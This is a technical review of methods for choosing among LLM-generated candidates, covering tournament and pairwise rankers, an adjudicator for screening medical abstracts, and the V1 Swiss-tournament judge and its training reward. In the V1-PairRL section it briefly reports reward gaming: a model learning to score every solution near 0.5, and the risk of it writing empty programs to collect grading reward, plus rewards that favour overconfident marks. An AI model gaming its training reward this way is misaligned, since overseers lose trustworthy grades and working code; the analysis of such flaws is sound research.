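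### The full matrix against the single run

Jiang and colleagues compared their three ways of picking a winner on older tasks, where one model generated all the candidates. Each measure in the table is based on overlap with a reference text, and higher is better.

| Task, model and measure | No ranker | Single run | MaxWins | MaxLogits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, PEGASUS (ROUGE-1) | 44.56 | 47.29 | 47.29 | 47.39 |
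| News summaries, GPT-3 (ROUGE-1) | 37.96 | 40.41 | 40.37 | 40.48 |
| Sentences from given words, T5-large (CIDEr) | 15.48 | 15.93 | 15.91 | 15.86 |
| Sentences from given words, GPT-3 (CIDEr) | 11.12 | 13.85 | 13.76 | 14.07 |
| Chinese to English, Opus-MT (BLEU) | 19.29 | 20.36 | 20.30 | 20.47 |

The paper describes MaxLogits as "much better" than MaxWins, but the two never differ by more than 0.31 points here. The single run did at least as well as MaxWins in every row. For 15 candidates, the single run takes 14 comparisons, while the full matrix takes 105.

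These results suggest that the single run performs well for the little computation it needs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same procedure for best-of-N selection. But summaries and translations from one model are often nearly equal in quality, so picking the second-best does little harm. When only one candidate is correct, the second-best is wrong, and the choice of procedure matters much more.

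### One correct answer among sixteen

Suppose exactly one of 16 answers is correct, and the ranker prefers it to a wrong one 86% of the time, about the accuracy of the best fuser in Tian and colleagues' tests. Suppose also that the ranker's errors are independent and that it picks at random between two wrong answers.

In a single run, the correct answer's chances depend on its place in the shuffled list. If it comes last, it has to win only one comparison. If it comes first or second, it has to win 15 in a row, and the chance of that is 0.86¹⁵, or about 10%. Averaging over all 16 places gives:

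(0.86 + 0.86² + … + 0.86¹⁵ + 0.86¹⁵) / 16 ≈ 0.35

A knockout tournament also takes 15 comparisons but spreads them more evenly among the answers. Sixteen answers become eight, then four, two and one, so the correct answer has to win four comparisons, compared with an average of 8.4 in the single run. Its chance of winning all four is 0.86⁴, or about 55%. The knockout is also faster because all the matches in a round can run at once. It needs four rounds, while the single run needs 15 sequential steps.

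If the ranker judges all 120 pairs, one loss doesn't eliminate an answer. The correct answer averages 15 × 0.86 = 12.9 wins. Each wrong answer averages about 7.1 wins, with 7 from its 14 comparisons with other wrong answers and 0.14 from its comparison with the correct one. The correct answer can usually lose two or three times and still finish first.

| Procedure | Comparisons | Chance of returning the correct answer |
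|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 6% |
| Single run | 15 | 35% |
| Knockout | 15 | 55% |
| Knockout, best of three votes per match | 45 | 80% |
| All pairs, most wins | 120 | about 90% |
| Knockout, best of seven votes per match | 105 | 96% |

If errors are independent, repeating each match in a knockout is a better use of calls than judging every pair. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) similarly describes using a knockout to find one winner, comparisons of all pairs to rate every answer, and repeated votes to make each comparison more reliable.

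Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove a general limit on how often a knockout with repeated votes fails:

chance of failure ≤ (1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(q − 0.5)²)

Here p is the chance that a generated answer is correct, N is the number of answers, K is the number of votes per match, and q is the chance that a single vote favours a correct answer over a wrong one. The first term covers the case where no candidate is correct. The second covers the risk of losing a correct answer in one of the rounds, and it shrinks as K grows only if q is above 50% for every pair of a correct and a wrong answer. The limit is cautious, since with 16 answers and q at 86% it takes 17 votes per match to bring the second term below 5%, while the direct calculation above shows that seven votes are enough to keep the risk that low.

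A knockout tournament gives less information about the losers, since half of the answers are compared only once. Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, had the judge mark both answers in every match and averaged each answer's marks. On university exam questions, with each pair judged in both orders, this raised the correlation between Llama 3.1 70B's marks and the experts' from 0.615 to 0.648. On translations, it lowered the correlation from 0.397 to 0.268.

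### Several correct answers, a useful order and repeated errors

The example assumes that only one answer is correct, which is the hardest case in which a correct answer exists. If each of the 16 answers instead has a 25% chance of being correct, the knockout returns a correct one about 87% of the time and the single run about 67%. Adding more answers of the same quality moves the knockout towards 100%, but the single run stays at about 67% because each further wrong answer has a 14% chance of displacing a correct one, however many comparisons the correct one has already won.

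Comparing all pairs also works well when several answers are correct. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that if the ranker always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, the answer with the most wins is always correct, however the ranker orders the correct answers among themselves. For example, with four correct answers and 12 wrong ones, each correct answer has at least 12 wins and each wrong one has at most 11.

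A useful starting order would help the single run most. If earlier evidence puts the likeliest answer last, that answer has to win only one comparison, and the chance of keeping it rises to 86%. BM25 supplies such an order for search results, but candidate answers usually lack one. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) notes that the draw can affect a knockout too, because it can determine whether an unusually persuasive wrong answer is eliminated before it meets the correct one.

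The assumption of independent errors is the most doubtful. As shown earlier, many judges give the same wrong verdict nearly every time they see the same pair. If the ranker permanently misjudges a random 14% of the pairs, all seven votes in a match agree, and the knockout's chance of selecting the correct answer falls from 96% back to 55%. Comparing all pairs still succeeds about 90% of the time, because it puts the correct answer against 15 different opponents instead of repeating the same comparison. But if the ranker is biased against some feature of the correct answer, such as its brevity, that answer will lose most of its comparisons and none of these procedures will select it.

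Chen, Pan and colleagues make the same distinction in theory. Their guarantee for a league, which ranks answers by average win rate, holds even if the ranker is consistently wrong about some pairs, as long as some correct answer has a higher average than every wrong one. On GPQA's science questions, they found only minor differences between the league and the knockout. They used a mixture of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to write the answers and to compare them, so the ranker was not independent.

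With four votes per match, the knockout raised accuracy from 45% with one answer to 55% with 64 answers. A knockout over eight answers, which took about 40 calls in all, did better than a majority vote over 64. Accuracy rose from 55% to 80% on questions where the models' answers were sometimes right and their comparisons mostly favoured the right ones. The gain was smaller over the full set because it also included questions where the comparisons favoured wrong answers or the models never produced a correct one.

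## An adjudicating ranker in the screening of medical studies

PairRanker kept only the best answers, but a ranker can also keep every answer and decide how much each one should count. Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026), in *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*, tried this on medical abstracts. Three small models answered questions about each abstract, and a larger model then either graded their answers or gave its own. Grading worked better than having the larger model answer, but a plain average of the small models' answers did about as well as grading for less than a fourteenth of the cost.

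### Putting the relevant abstracts first

A systematic review gathers all the studies that bear on a question, such as how accurate rapid malaria tests are. The reviewers search a database, read the title and abstract of every result, then read in full the few studies that might qualify. The search often returns thousands of abstracts, most of them irrelevant. If a model puts the relevant ones first, the reviewers may be able to stop before reading every abstract.

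The abstracts come from a benchmark that Kanoulas, Li and colleagues built from 31 reviews published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence (*CLEF 2019 Technology Assisted Reviews in Empirical Medicine Overview*, 2019). An abstract counts as relevant if the original reviewers kept it for full reading. Akinseloyin and colleagues used 28 of the reviews, eight on diagnostic tests (26,830 abstracts in all) and 20 on treatments (39,792). On average, 5.8% of a review's abstracts were relevant.

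Average precision is based on the share of relevant abstracts among those listed so far, measured at each relevant abstract and then averaged. If a list of five has relevant abstracts in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Mean average precision (MAP) is the average of this score over all reviews.

Work saved over sampling at 95% recall measures how much reading the order saves:

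work saved = share of abstracts still unread when 95% of the relevant ones have been found − 0.05

The 0.05 is subtracted because reading in random order would also leave about 5% unread at that point. Suppose 20 of 1,000 abstracts are relevant and the nineteenth relevant one is in place 300. The reviewers can leave 700 unread, so the work saved is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Work saved depends on where the last few relevant abstracts are ranked, whereas MAP depends mainly on the top of the list.

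### From answers to scores

The scoring method comes from *A question-answering framework for automated abstract screening using large language models* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2024). GPT-3.5 turned each review's selection criteria into at most five questions, such as whether a study is qualitative. A model answers each question about an abstract "Positive", "Negative" or "Neutral" and explains why. BART, an older and smaller language model, then reads the answer and explanation and estimates the probability that they are positive in tone. That probability is the abstract's score on the question, and the method adds up the scores on all the questions.

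In the 2026 study, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered the questions. The researchers combined their answers in four ways.

**Majority voting**, despite its name, averages the three models' scores instead of counting votes. Scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 average 0.57, although two of the three scores are closer to no.

**Debate** shows each model the other two models' answers and explanations and lets it change its own answer. BART then scores the new answer without the explanation, because an explanation of why the old answer was wrong could sound negative. If two abstracts have the same score, the model's stated confidence breaks the tie.

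The adjudicator is Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model that wrote none of the three answers. It receives the question, the title and abstract, and all three answers with their explanations. It then gives its own answer, which BART scores.

**The adjudicator as a ranker** is the same model with the same information. It also grades each of the three answers from 0 to 1, and the grades become weights on the original scores:

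ranker's score = (g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + g₃s₃) / 3

Here s is the score of a model's answer and g is its grade.

This ranker grades three answers side by side, which is closer to pointwise scoring, and is never given two abstracts together. Despite its name, it doesn't compare pairs, either exhaustively or with a sliding window. Comparing every pair of abstracts in an average-sized review would take about 2.8 million comparisons.

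### What the grades can change

An ordinary weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, but this formula always divides by three. Since no grade exceeds 1, the ranker's score cannot exceed the plain average. Suppose one model rightly accepts a relevant abstract (0.9) and two wrongly reject it (0.1 each). An irrelevant abstract gets the same three scores. Voting gives both abstracts 0.37. If the adjudicator grades right answers 1 and wrong ones 0.2, the ranker places the relevant abstract higher, at 0.31 against 0.13.

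But the relevant abstract still ranks below one on which all three models were unsure, which gets 0.45 from scores of 0.5 and grades of 0.9. Dividing by the sum of the grades would have given the relevant abstract 0.67 and the doubtful one 0.50. The published formula can lower a study that the models wrongly accepted, but it can't raise one that they wrongly rejected.

The grades were also high. For the diagnostic reviews, they averaged 0.92 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.86 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.76 for Haiku. If most grades are close together, the ranker's order will be close to the order from voting, which costs much less.

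Akinseloyin and colleagues acknowledge that the adjudicator may favour answers from its own model family. On the treatment reviews, the adjudicator gave GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same average grade (0.89), yet it chose Gemini's answer as the best of the three 45% of the time and GPT's 14% of the time. GPT's own MAP on those reviews was slightly higher than Gemini's. Always showing the answers in the same order could produce a similar imbalance. The ranker's formula doesn't use the choice of best answer, so a bias affects the ranking only if it also affects the grades.

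### Why rank instead of judge

The researchers think the ranker has an advantage because weighted averaging preserves different views, while a judge settles on a single answer. They don't mention overconfidence. The adjudicator's output includes its confidence, but neither formula uses it, and the study doesn't test whether it is justified.

Ranking could still limit the damage from an overconfident adjudicator. If the adjudicator wrongly answers "Positive", the abstract gets a high score even if all three small models rejected it. A ranker can't give such an abstract a high score, because it can only reduce the scores produced by the small models' answers. But it can leave a relevant abstract with a low score by giving a low grade to the only model that accepted it.

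### Results and cost

The costs below are for all 28 reviews. The judge and the ranker cost the same because one reply from the adjudicator contains both its answer and its grades.

| Method | MAP, diagnostic | MAP, treatment | Work saved, diagnostic | Work saved, treatment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.182 | 0.290 | 0.407 | 0.430 | $70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.266 | 0.389 | 0.529 | 0.481 | $13 |
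| GPT-4o Mini | 0.271 | 0.395 | 0.428 | 0.464 | $28 |
| Majority voting | 0.341 | 0.462 | 0.680 | 0.606 | $111 |
| Haiku after debate | 0.286 | 0.419 | 0.540 | 0.599 | $224 |
| Adjudicator as judge | 0.284 | 0.427 | 0.550 | 0.517 | $1,613 |
| Adjudicator as ranker | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.593 | 0.525 | $1,613 |
| Average of judge and ranker | 0.352 | 0.463 | 0.594 | 0.589 | $1,613 |

The ranker beat the judge on both measures and both sets of reviews. According to the paper's abstract, voting had the highest MAP on both sets, but the ranker's was slightly higher on the diagnostic reviews, and the average of judge and ranker was slightly higher on both. Voting's advantages are its price and the work it saved, which was 8 to 9 points more than the ranker saved. The ranker may have saved less work partly because it could not move wrongly rejected studies up the list, and reviewers reach those studies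 last.

Debate helped Haiku, the weakest model, far more than the others. After debating, it saved more work on the treatment reviews than either adjudicator did, at about a seventh of the cost. GPT-4o Mini's MAP did not improve on either set. Debate also made the models agree more, so averaging their answers after the debate gave a lower MAP than averaging their original answers (0.328 against 0.341 on the diagnostic reviews, and 0.456 against 0.462 on the treatment reviews).

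The paper doesn't give the number of calls, but the token costs fit one adjudicator call per abstract, covering all the questions together. That would be 66,622 calls to Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus three times as many to the small models. Most of the extra cost comes from the larger model's price, which was 23 times GPT-4o Mini's per input token. Adjudication cost about 2.4 cents per abstract and voting 0.17 cents. The researchers estimate that one human reviewer would cost at least 186 times as much as voting, or about 13 times as much as adjudication. Paying for a ranker would therefore make sense if it saved reviewers more reading than voting did, but here it saved them less.

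### Are the differences significant?

Voting's lead over the individual models is well supported. Akinseloyin and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for MAP and below 0.01 for work saved, and present these as holding for both sets of reviews. But the diagnostic set has only eight reviews, too few for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, one of the tests they used for MAP, to give a p-value below about 0.004. That test's MAP result therefore can't be for the diagnostic reviews alone, and probably comes from pooling all 28.

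The main text reports no significance test of the ranker against the judge or against voting. The standard deviations allow a rough check. They are large (about 0.17 for MAP on the diagnostic reviews and 0.26 on the treatment reviews) because some reviews are much harder than others. The result depends on how strongly the two methods' scores correlate across reviews. If the correlation is 0.9, the ranker's lead over the judge in MAP is not significant at the 5% level on either set. At 0.95, the lead on the diagnostic reviews becomes significant.

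The ranker and voting differ in MAP by 0.01 or less, which is too little to tell them apart. Voting's lead in work saved is better supported. If the correlation were 0.9, that lead would be significant on the 20 treatment reviews, but even then not on the eight diagnostic ones.

### Ties may explain much of the ranker's lead

The judge and the ranker use the same model and the same information, but comparing them may not be a clean test of ranking against judging, because their scores may differ in how finely they separate the abstracts. According to the paper's text, BART takes the judge's answer and explanation as input, but the formula includes only the answer. If the formula is right, each question can produce only three scores, one for each permitted answer, and five questions can produce at most 21 different totals. An average review has about 2,400 abstracts, so many would tie. The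 ranker avoids this because it uses the small models' original scores, which reflect their explanations and can take almost any value.

Another experiment fits this explanation. The researchers mixed each score equally with a measure of the similarity between the abstract's wording and the selection criteria. This similarity varies continuously, so it breaks ties. By itself, it ranked the abstracts rather poorly, with a MAP of 0.271 on both sets.

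| Method | MAP, diagnostic, without and with similarity | MAP, treatment, without and with similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0.341 / 0.360 | 0.462 / 0.470 |
| Adjudicator as ranker | 0.345 / 0.378 | 0.452 / not given |
| Adjudicator as judge | 0.284 / 0.364 | 0.427 / 0.482 |
| GPT-4o Mini after debate | 0.271 / 0.348 | 0.376 / 0.447 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash after debate | 0.276 / 0.376 | 0.402 / 0.470 |
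| Haiku after debate | 0.286 / 0.368 | 0.419 / 0.459 |

The judge and the debaters, whose answers BART scored without explanations, gained 0.04 to 0.10. Voting and the ranker gained 0.01 to 0.03. The judge overtook voting on both sets, and the fact that weaker methods have more room to improve wouldn't explain that. On the diagnostic reviews, the ranker's lead over the judge shrank from 0.061 to 0.014, so much of its original lead probably came from its finer scores. The study is therefore only weak evidence that ranking other models' answers is better than judging afresh.

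Better relevance scores may also improve screening more cheaply than adding an adjudicator. *LGAR* (Jaumann, Wiedholz and Friedrich, 2025) used a language model to grade each abstract's relevance on a scale, then a second model to reorder the results. On 57 reviews, this raised MAP by 5 to 10 points over earlier question-answering methods. Voting gained about 7 points over the best single model, though on different reviews.

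### When averaging is enough

Voting works here because every answer reduces to a number that means the same thing whichever model produced it. Like self-consistency, it doesn't suit essays or proofs, which still need a ranker or some other way to choose. It also needs models that make different mistakes, and the three models' rankings correlated at only about 0.5. Two models did nearly as well as three. On the treatment reviews, GPT-4o Mini and Haiku together matched the MAP of all three (0.46) and saved almost as much work (0.57 against 0.61).

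The study has no result for Gemini 1.5 Pro answering the questions alone, so it is unclear whether reading the small models' answers helped the judge or made it worse, as happened with some of Tian and colleagues' fusers. All four models in the screening study date from 2024, and a current model might grade the answers more accurately.

Even with the best ranking, reviewers don't know when to stop screening. The work-saved figures assume that they can tell when they have found 95% of the relevant studies, but they can't in a new review, which lacks the benchmark's labels. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) ranked abstracts for several Cochrane reviews with GPT-5 and with ASReview, a specialised screening tool. Some studies that belonged in the reviews still ranked low, and the researchers concluded that people need to check every abstract.

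## A model comparing its own solutions in a Swiss tournament

Computer programs cannot be averaged like relevance scores, so a model that has written 16 programs for one task must return one of them, often without tests to run. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model that wrote the solutions compares them two at a time. This ranker is not independent, but self-preference matters less than usual because the model wrote every candidate. The system consists of V1-Infer, which uses an existing model to pick a solution, and V1-PairRL, which trains a model to both write and compare solutions.

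### Marks without a common scale

Singh and colleagues argue that marks given separately have no common scale, so a solution marked 9 is not necessarily better than one marked 8. They point out that in models such as Bradley–Terry, comparisons determine the candidates' strengths only up to an order-preserving transformation, but Landesberg noted that such a transformation never changes the winner. The paper's coding examples show more serious faults, where the model gives most solutions the same mark or marks a wrong solution above a correct one.

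In one task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had to write a program that assigns to each group the first number in a list that divides the group's size. It wrote 16 solutions, four of them correct. When it scored each solution separately, it gave 10 out of 10 to nine wrong solutions and three correct ones, while the fourth correct solution got a 3. A random pick from the 12 top scorers would have been correct 25% of the time, no better than a random pick from all 16. The system chose the first of the tied solutions, but that program was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared solutions in pairs, a faster, correct one ranked first.

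In another task, about changing blocks of ones and zeros in a string, only one of the 16 solutions was correct. The model gave it an 8 and gave a wrong solution a 10. A finer scale would not have helped, because the model scored the wrong solution higher. The correct solution won every direct comparison.

Some results depended on how separate marking broke ties, which was by picking the first solution with the top score. On a third task, 14 of the 16 solutions were correct and 15 got a 10, but the first of those 15 was wrong. A random choice among them would have been right 93% of the time. On a fourth task, every solution got a 10, and separate marking succeeded by luck because the only correct solution came first, while comparison ranked that solution last.

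*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example of how a rival answer can expose an error. The problem asks for the smallest product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. The answer is 1/576, but 67 of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions gave 576, and only 45 were correct. One wrong solution assumed that each number had to be greater than 1. When the model graded this solution alone, it gave it a 10 in 19 of 20 trials. When it graded the same solution in random groups of four, it gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one group, the model identified a conflict between the final answers, reread the question and found that numbers below 1 were allowed. Such help depends on disagreement between the candidates, so it is least likely when they all share the same mistake.

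### From two marks to a weighted score

In each comparison, V1-Infer's judge reads the task and two solutions, reasons about them, and gives each a mark from 1 to 10. The higher mark wins, and equal marks are a tie. The gap between the marks r_i and r_j sets the weight of the result:

w = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, 0.1)

A 10 against a 1 has a weight of 1. The minimum of 0.1 applies only to ties, since a gap of one mark already gives 0.111. A solution's score is its weighted win rate:

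score = sum of (w × v) / sum of w

Here v is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose a solution has played three matches:

| Its mark and its opponent's | Weight | Result (v) | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 7 | 0.100 | ½ | 0.050 |
| Total | 0.878 | | 0.717 |

Its score is 0.717 / 0.878, or about 0.82. With equal weights, one win, one loss and one tie would give 0.50. The weighted score is higher because the clear win counts six times as much as the narrow loss.

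### Choosing the opponents

V1-Infer chooses its pairs using a version of the Swiss system, which is common in chess and many e-sports. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021) describe the usual rules in *The efficacy of tournament designs*. A tournament has a fixed number of rounds, each round pairs players with about the same score, no two players meet twice, and nobody is eliminated after a loss. The player with the most wins comes first.

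V1-Infer begins with a coverage phase in which every solution plays at least two matches. The first opponents are random. After that, the program pairs each solution that still needs matches with the available opponent whose score is closest. Without this phase, a solution could fall to the bottom because of one unlucky match. For 16 solutions, the phase takes about 16 comparisons.

The Swiss phase uses the remaining comparisons. The program sorts the solutions by score, then works down the list, pairing each one with the solution closest in score among the next eight places. After the matches, it updates the scores and sorts again. Matches within a round can run at the same time.

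Singh and colleagues set the number of comparisons at one, two or three times the number of solutions. For 16 solutions, the largest setting is 48 comparisons, against 120 for all pairs, so each solution meets an average of six opponents instead of 15. The difference grows with the number of solutions. For 128 solutions, the largest setting is 384 comparisons, against 8,128 for all pairs. At the smallest setting, coverage takes up nearly all the comparisons and leaves almost none for the Swiss phase.

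Unlike the usual Swiss rules, the detailed algorithm allows rematches. It pairs solutions with the smallest difference in score and uses past matches only to break ties. It has no step that repeats a comparison with the order reversed. In the Swiss phase of the published pseudocode, the higher-ranked solution is always solution A, so a judge that favours the first slot would favour the solution already ahead. Randomising the order would remove this advantage without adding any calls.

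### When near-equals are worth comparing

Pairing solutions of similar strength is useful because the matches that are hardest to predict give the most information. If one solution has won every match and another has lost every match, a match between them will probably just confirm what their scores already indicate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is most informative when each solution has a 50% chance of winning.

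But a judge is also least reliable when two answers are close in quality. Landesberg looked at pairs of answers that got the same mark when judged separately, but where the reference scores favored one. When GPT-5 compared the two directly, it picked the better answer in 66.3% of pairs with a small difference in quality and 94.1% of pairs with a large one. With code, a program either passes its tests or fails, so if the top two solutions are both correct, comparing them again cannot improve the final choice.

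Simulations of sports tournaments also suggest that the Swiss system is better at ranking a whole field than at finding the best player. Sziklai and colleagues simulated 32 players under six sets of winning chances, comparing five Swiss rounds with a knockout in which the losers played on for the lower places. Both formats used 80 matches. The Swiss system put fewer pairs of players in the wrong order in 56% to 94% of the simulated tournaments, depending on the winning chances, but had no clear advantage in finding the best player. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) cites a simpler case with eight players and three rounds, where the stronger player always wins. The first and last places are then correct, but the middle ones may not be.

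V1-Infer only has to return one solution, yet its Swiss phase uses about as many comparisons on the lower half of the list as on the upper half. Its scores also don't adjust for the strength of a solution's opponents. *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments* (2021) notes that a player's final rank depends heavily on the opponents the system assigns, a problem that doesn't arise when everyone plays everyone. Pairing leaders with leaders reduces the chance that a solution finishes first by beating weak opponents, but it also lowers the win rates of good solutions that meet each other.

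### The rating gap as confidence

The weights are based on the gap between two marks, which is taken as a measure of the judge's confidence in its verdict. Singh and colleagues call this gap a "confidence proxy" in slides for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Overconfidence can therefore still affect the weights, even though the judge never states a probability.

Suppose a correct solution wins three matches by one mark each, then loses a fourth because the judge wrongly gives it a 1 and its opponent a 10. The three wins have a combined weight of 0.333 and the loss has a weight of 1, so the solution's score is 0.333 / 1.333, or 0.25. Counting the matches equally would give 0.75. PairRanker's default method has the same weakness because it adds up margins.

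Weighting helps only if verdicts with wide gaps between marks are right more often than those with narrow gaps. Singh and colleagues describe the marks as calibrated but don't report how accuracy varies with the gap, or how V1-Infer performs with equal weights. Results from other judges are discouraging. When Yu and colleagues had Gemma choose between passages from the 2019 search data, its average confidence was 97.9% when it was right and 96.4% when it was wrong. Landesberg found that a small margin between separate marks was a weak sign of error, and that disagreement between repeated judgments was a better one. Neither study measured gaps between marks that a judge gave side by side, so V1-Infer's weights could still work better than these results suggest.

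A safer weight might come from asking about each pair in both orders. Badshah and colleagues found that this measures uncertainty better than the usual confidence figures do. With two calls per pair, the same 48 calls would cover only 24 pairs.

### Results against separate marking

Singh and colleagues compared V1-Infer with a judge that marked each solution once on the same scale from 1 to 10. On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 66.06% with separate marks to 73.33% with comparisons, a gain of 12 problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 46.1%. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, the gains were 10.0 and 6.7 percentage points, but the set has only 30 problems, so these are gains of three problems and two.

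They also tried V1-Infer on SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each and then judged them, seeing only the report and the proposed changes.

| Method on SWE-bench Lite | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| First patch, no judging | 26.3% |
| Separate marks | 28.3% |
| V1-Infer | 33.3% |

Choosing by separate marks was barely better than taking the first patch. In one case, a plotting library could not save a figure that had a draggable legend. The patch that won the comparisons fixed the code shared by all draggable objects, while the patch with the best separate mark addressed only legends and did not resolve the issue. In a case from the web framework Django, comparison chose an elaborate two-file patch that failed, while separate marking chose a short one that worked. Singh and colleagues suggest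 that the more complex patch looked more thorough beside a simpler one.

These tests gave both methods the same solutions but not the same number of calls. Marking 16 solutions separately takes 16 calls, while V1-Infer can use 48. In a fairer test, each method had 64 calls for writing and judging together. The pairwise method used them for 16 solutions and 48 comparisons, and the pointwise method used them for 32 solutions and one mark for each. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on the code benchmarks was about 45% for the pairwise method and 33% for the pointwise method.

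That 12-point gap is larger than the 4.3 and 6.7 points that the same model gained from comparison on two of the code benchmarks with 16 solutions. Writing more solutions may have made separate marking worse, perhaps because it gave the judge more wrong solutions to overrate. The test also leaves out the obvious alternative of writing 16 solutions and marking each one three times. Averaging the three marks would break some of the ties. A comparison prompt contains two solutions and is therefore longer, so an equal number of calls does not mean equal compute.

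Buvanesh and colleagues tested marking each solution separately and repeatedly, with 128 solutions per problem, and measured the cost in dollars. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems, this approach, V1-Infer and their own method reached similar peak accuracy. Comparing solutions still reduced ranking errors, but much of V1-Infer's advantage in final accuracy on that benchmark may have come from making more judging calls.

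V1-Infer also did well against recursive self-aggregation, a method that repeatedly shows the model a few of its solutions and asks it to write a better one. On LiveCodeBench v6, V1-Infer reached 76% with 48 judging calls, a higher score than aggregation achieved with 144 or more calls. Rewriting can lose a rare correct solution, which comparison avoids because it leaves every candidate intact.

### Random opponents do about as well

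The Swiss pairing itself may contribute little. On LiveCodeBench v6 with GPT-OSS-20B and 48 comparisons, Singh and colleagues report 76.3% for V1-Infer and 72.5% for random pairs, or 100 and 95 correct out of 131 problems. In later slides, they report a lead of 6.1 points at the same budget, or eight problems.

Buvanesh and colleagues repeated the comparison using V1's code, with 128 solutions per problem and 20 runs. They measured ranking error, the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the incorrect solution scores at least as high. At larger budgets, random pairing had a similar or lower ranking error on both LiveCodeBench v6 and HMMT. The tests differ in that ranking error covers the whole list instead of only first place, and the published random method averages the marks instead of weighting the wins. But the result shows that a simpler procedure can rank solutions at least as well.

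The SCORPIO method shuffles the solutions into random groups of four, has the model mark each group together in one call, and repeats this with new groups. Marking all 16 solutions once takes four calls. Each solution's final score is its average mark. On HMMT and a set of puzzles, SCORPIO's peak accuracy was 2 to 7 points above the better of V1-Infer and marking each solution separately.

To find out why more judging stops helping, Buvanesh and colleagues split the ranking error in two. If repeated runs put an incorrect solution above a correct one with probability p, then:

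p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term, squared bias, is large when the judge makes the same mistake nearly every time. The second, variance, is largest when the judge is equally likely to rank the pair either way. For a pair that the judge misranks 90% of the time, squared bias is 0.81 and variance is 0.09. More judging reduced the variance, but the bias levelled off. After 20 rounds of SCORPIO, bias accounted for 66% to 87% of the error.

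These stable mistakes also limit the benefit of writing more solutions. No method of choosing can beat pass@N, the chance that at least one of N solutions is correct. On LiveCodeBench v6, V1-Infer with GPT-OSS-20B fell about 5 points short of pass@N with eight solutions and 11 points short with 128. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also fell short, by about 9 points, when it used SCORPIO to choose among eight attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

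A different judge reduced the stable errors. Qwen3.5-4B wrote 128 solutions per problem, and SCORPIO ranked them with either the same model or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Switching to GPT-OSS-20B raised accuracy from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench v6. Greater ability probably explains much of the gain, because GPT-OSS-20B is the stronger model and a larger Qwen model also improved the results. Independence may also contribute, since Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B had about the same bias on LiveCodeBench v6 but disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs.

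### Training the writer to compare

V1-PairRL uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write and compare solutions at the same time. The earlier *Putting the Value Back in RL*, by Sareen, Moss and colleagues, also trained one model to solve problems and check solutions, but V1-PairRL has the model check them in pairs. At each step, the model writes four solutions to a programming problem, and tests determine which are correct. The model then grades these solutions in pairs, and the training rewards it for both correct programs and accurate grades.

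The reward for a comparison first converts each mark to a value v between 0 and 1. The true value y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Each solution in the pair earns:

reward = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| is at most 0.2, and 0 otherwise

The pair's reward is the average of the rewards for the two scores. If the model scores a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.4, the first score earns 0.9 and the second earns nothing, so the average is 0.45. Singh and colleagues added the cut-off because without it the model learned to score every solution about 0.5, which is never badly wrong but doesn't show which solution is better.

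This reward could make the marks overconfident. Suppose the model has good reason to think a solution is 60% likely to be correct. An honest value of 0.6 earns nothing, whatever the outcome. A value of 1 earns 0.6 on average and a value of 0 earns 0.4, so the model does best by giving a 1. Removing the cut-off would not solve this, because a value of 0.6 would then earn 0.52 on average, still less than a value of 1. A reward based on squared error, as in the Brier score, would be highest on average for the honest value.

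Training also leaves out pairs in which both solutions are wrong. Otherwise the model could write empty programs, correctly mark them as wrong, and collect the reward. But with those pairs left out, whenever one solution in a training pair is wrong, the other is correct. The model might learn to rely on that and give high marks to the better-looking of two wrong solutions. Singh and colleagues don't report calibration after training, so neither effect is certain. If the marks cluster at 1 and 10, most gaps will be 0 or 9, and V1-Infer will give nearly every decisive verdict full weight, even when the verdict is wrong.

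Accuracy did improve. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways and tested it on three code benchmarks. V1-PairRL beat a version that learned to mark solutions separately by 6.5 to 7.3 points. Both versions had the same cut-off, but pushing marks to the extremes may hurt separate marking more because it creates more ties at the top.

The third version learned only to write solutions. The table gives V1-PairRL's lead over it, in points.

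| Benchmark | One solution, no judging | 16 solutions, V1-Infer |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
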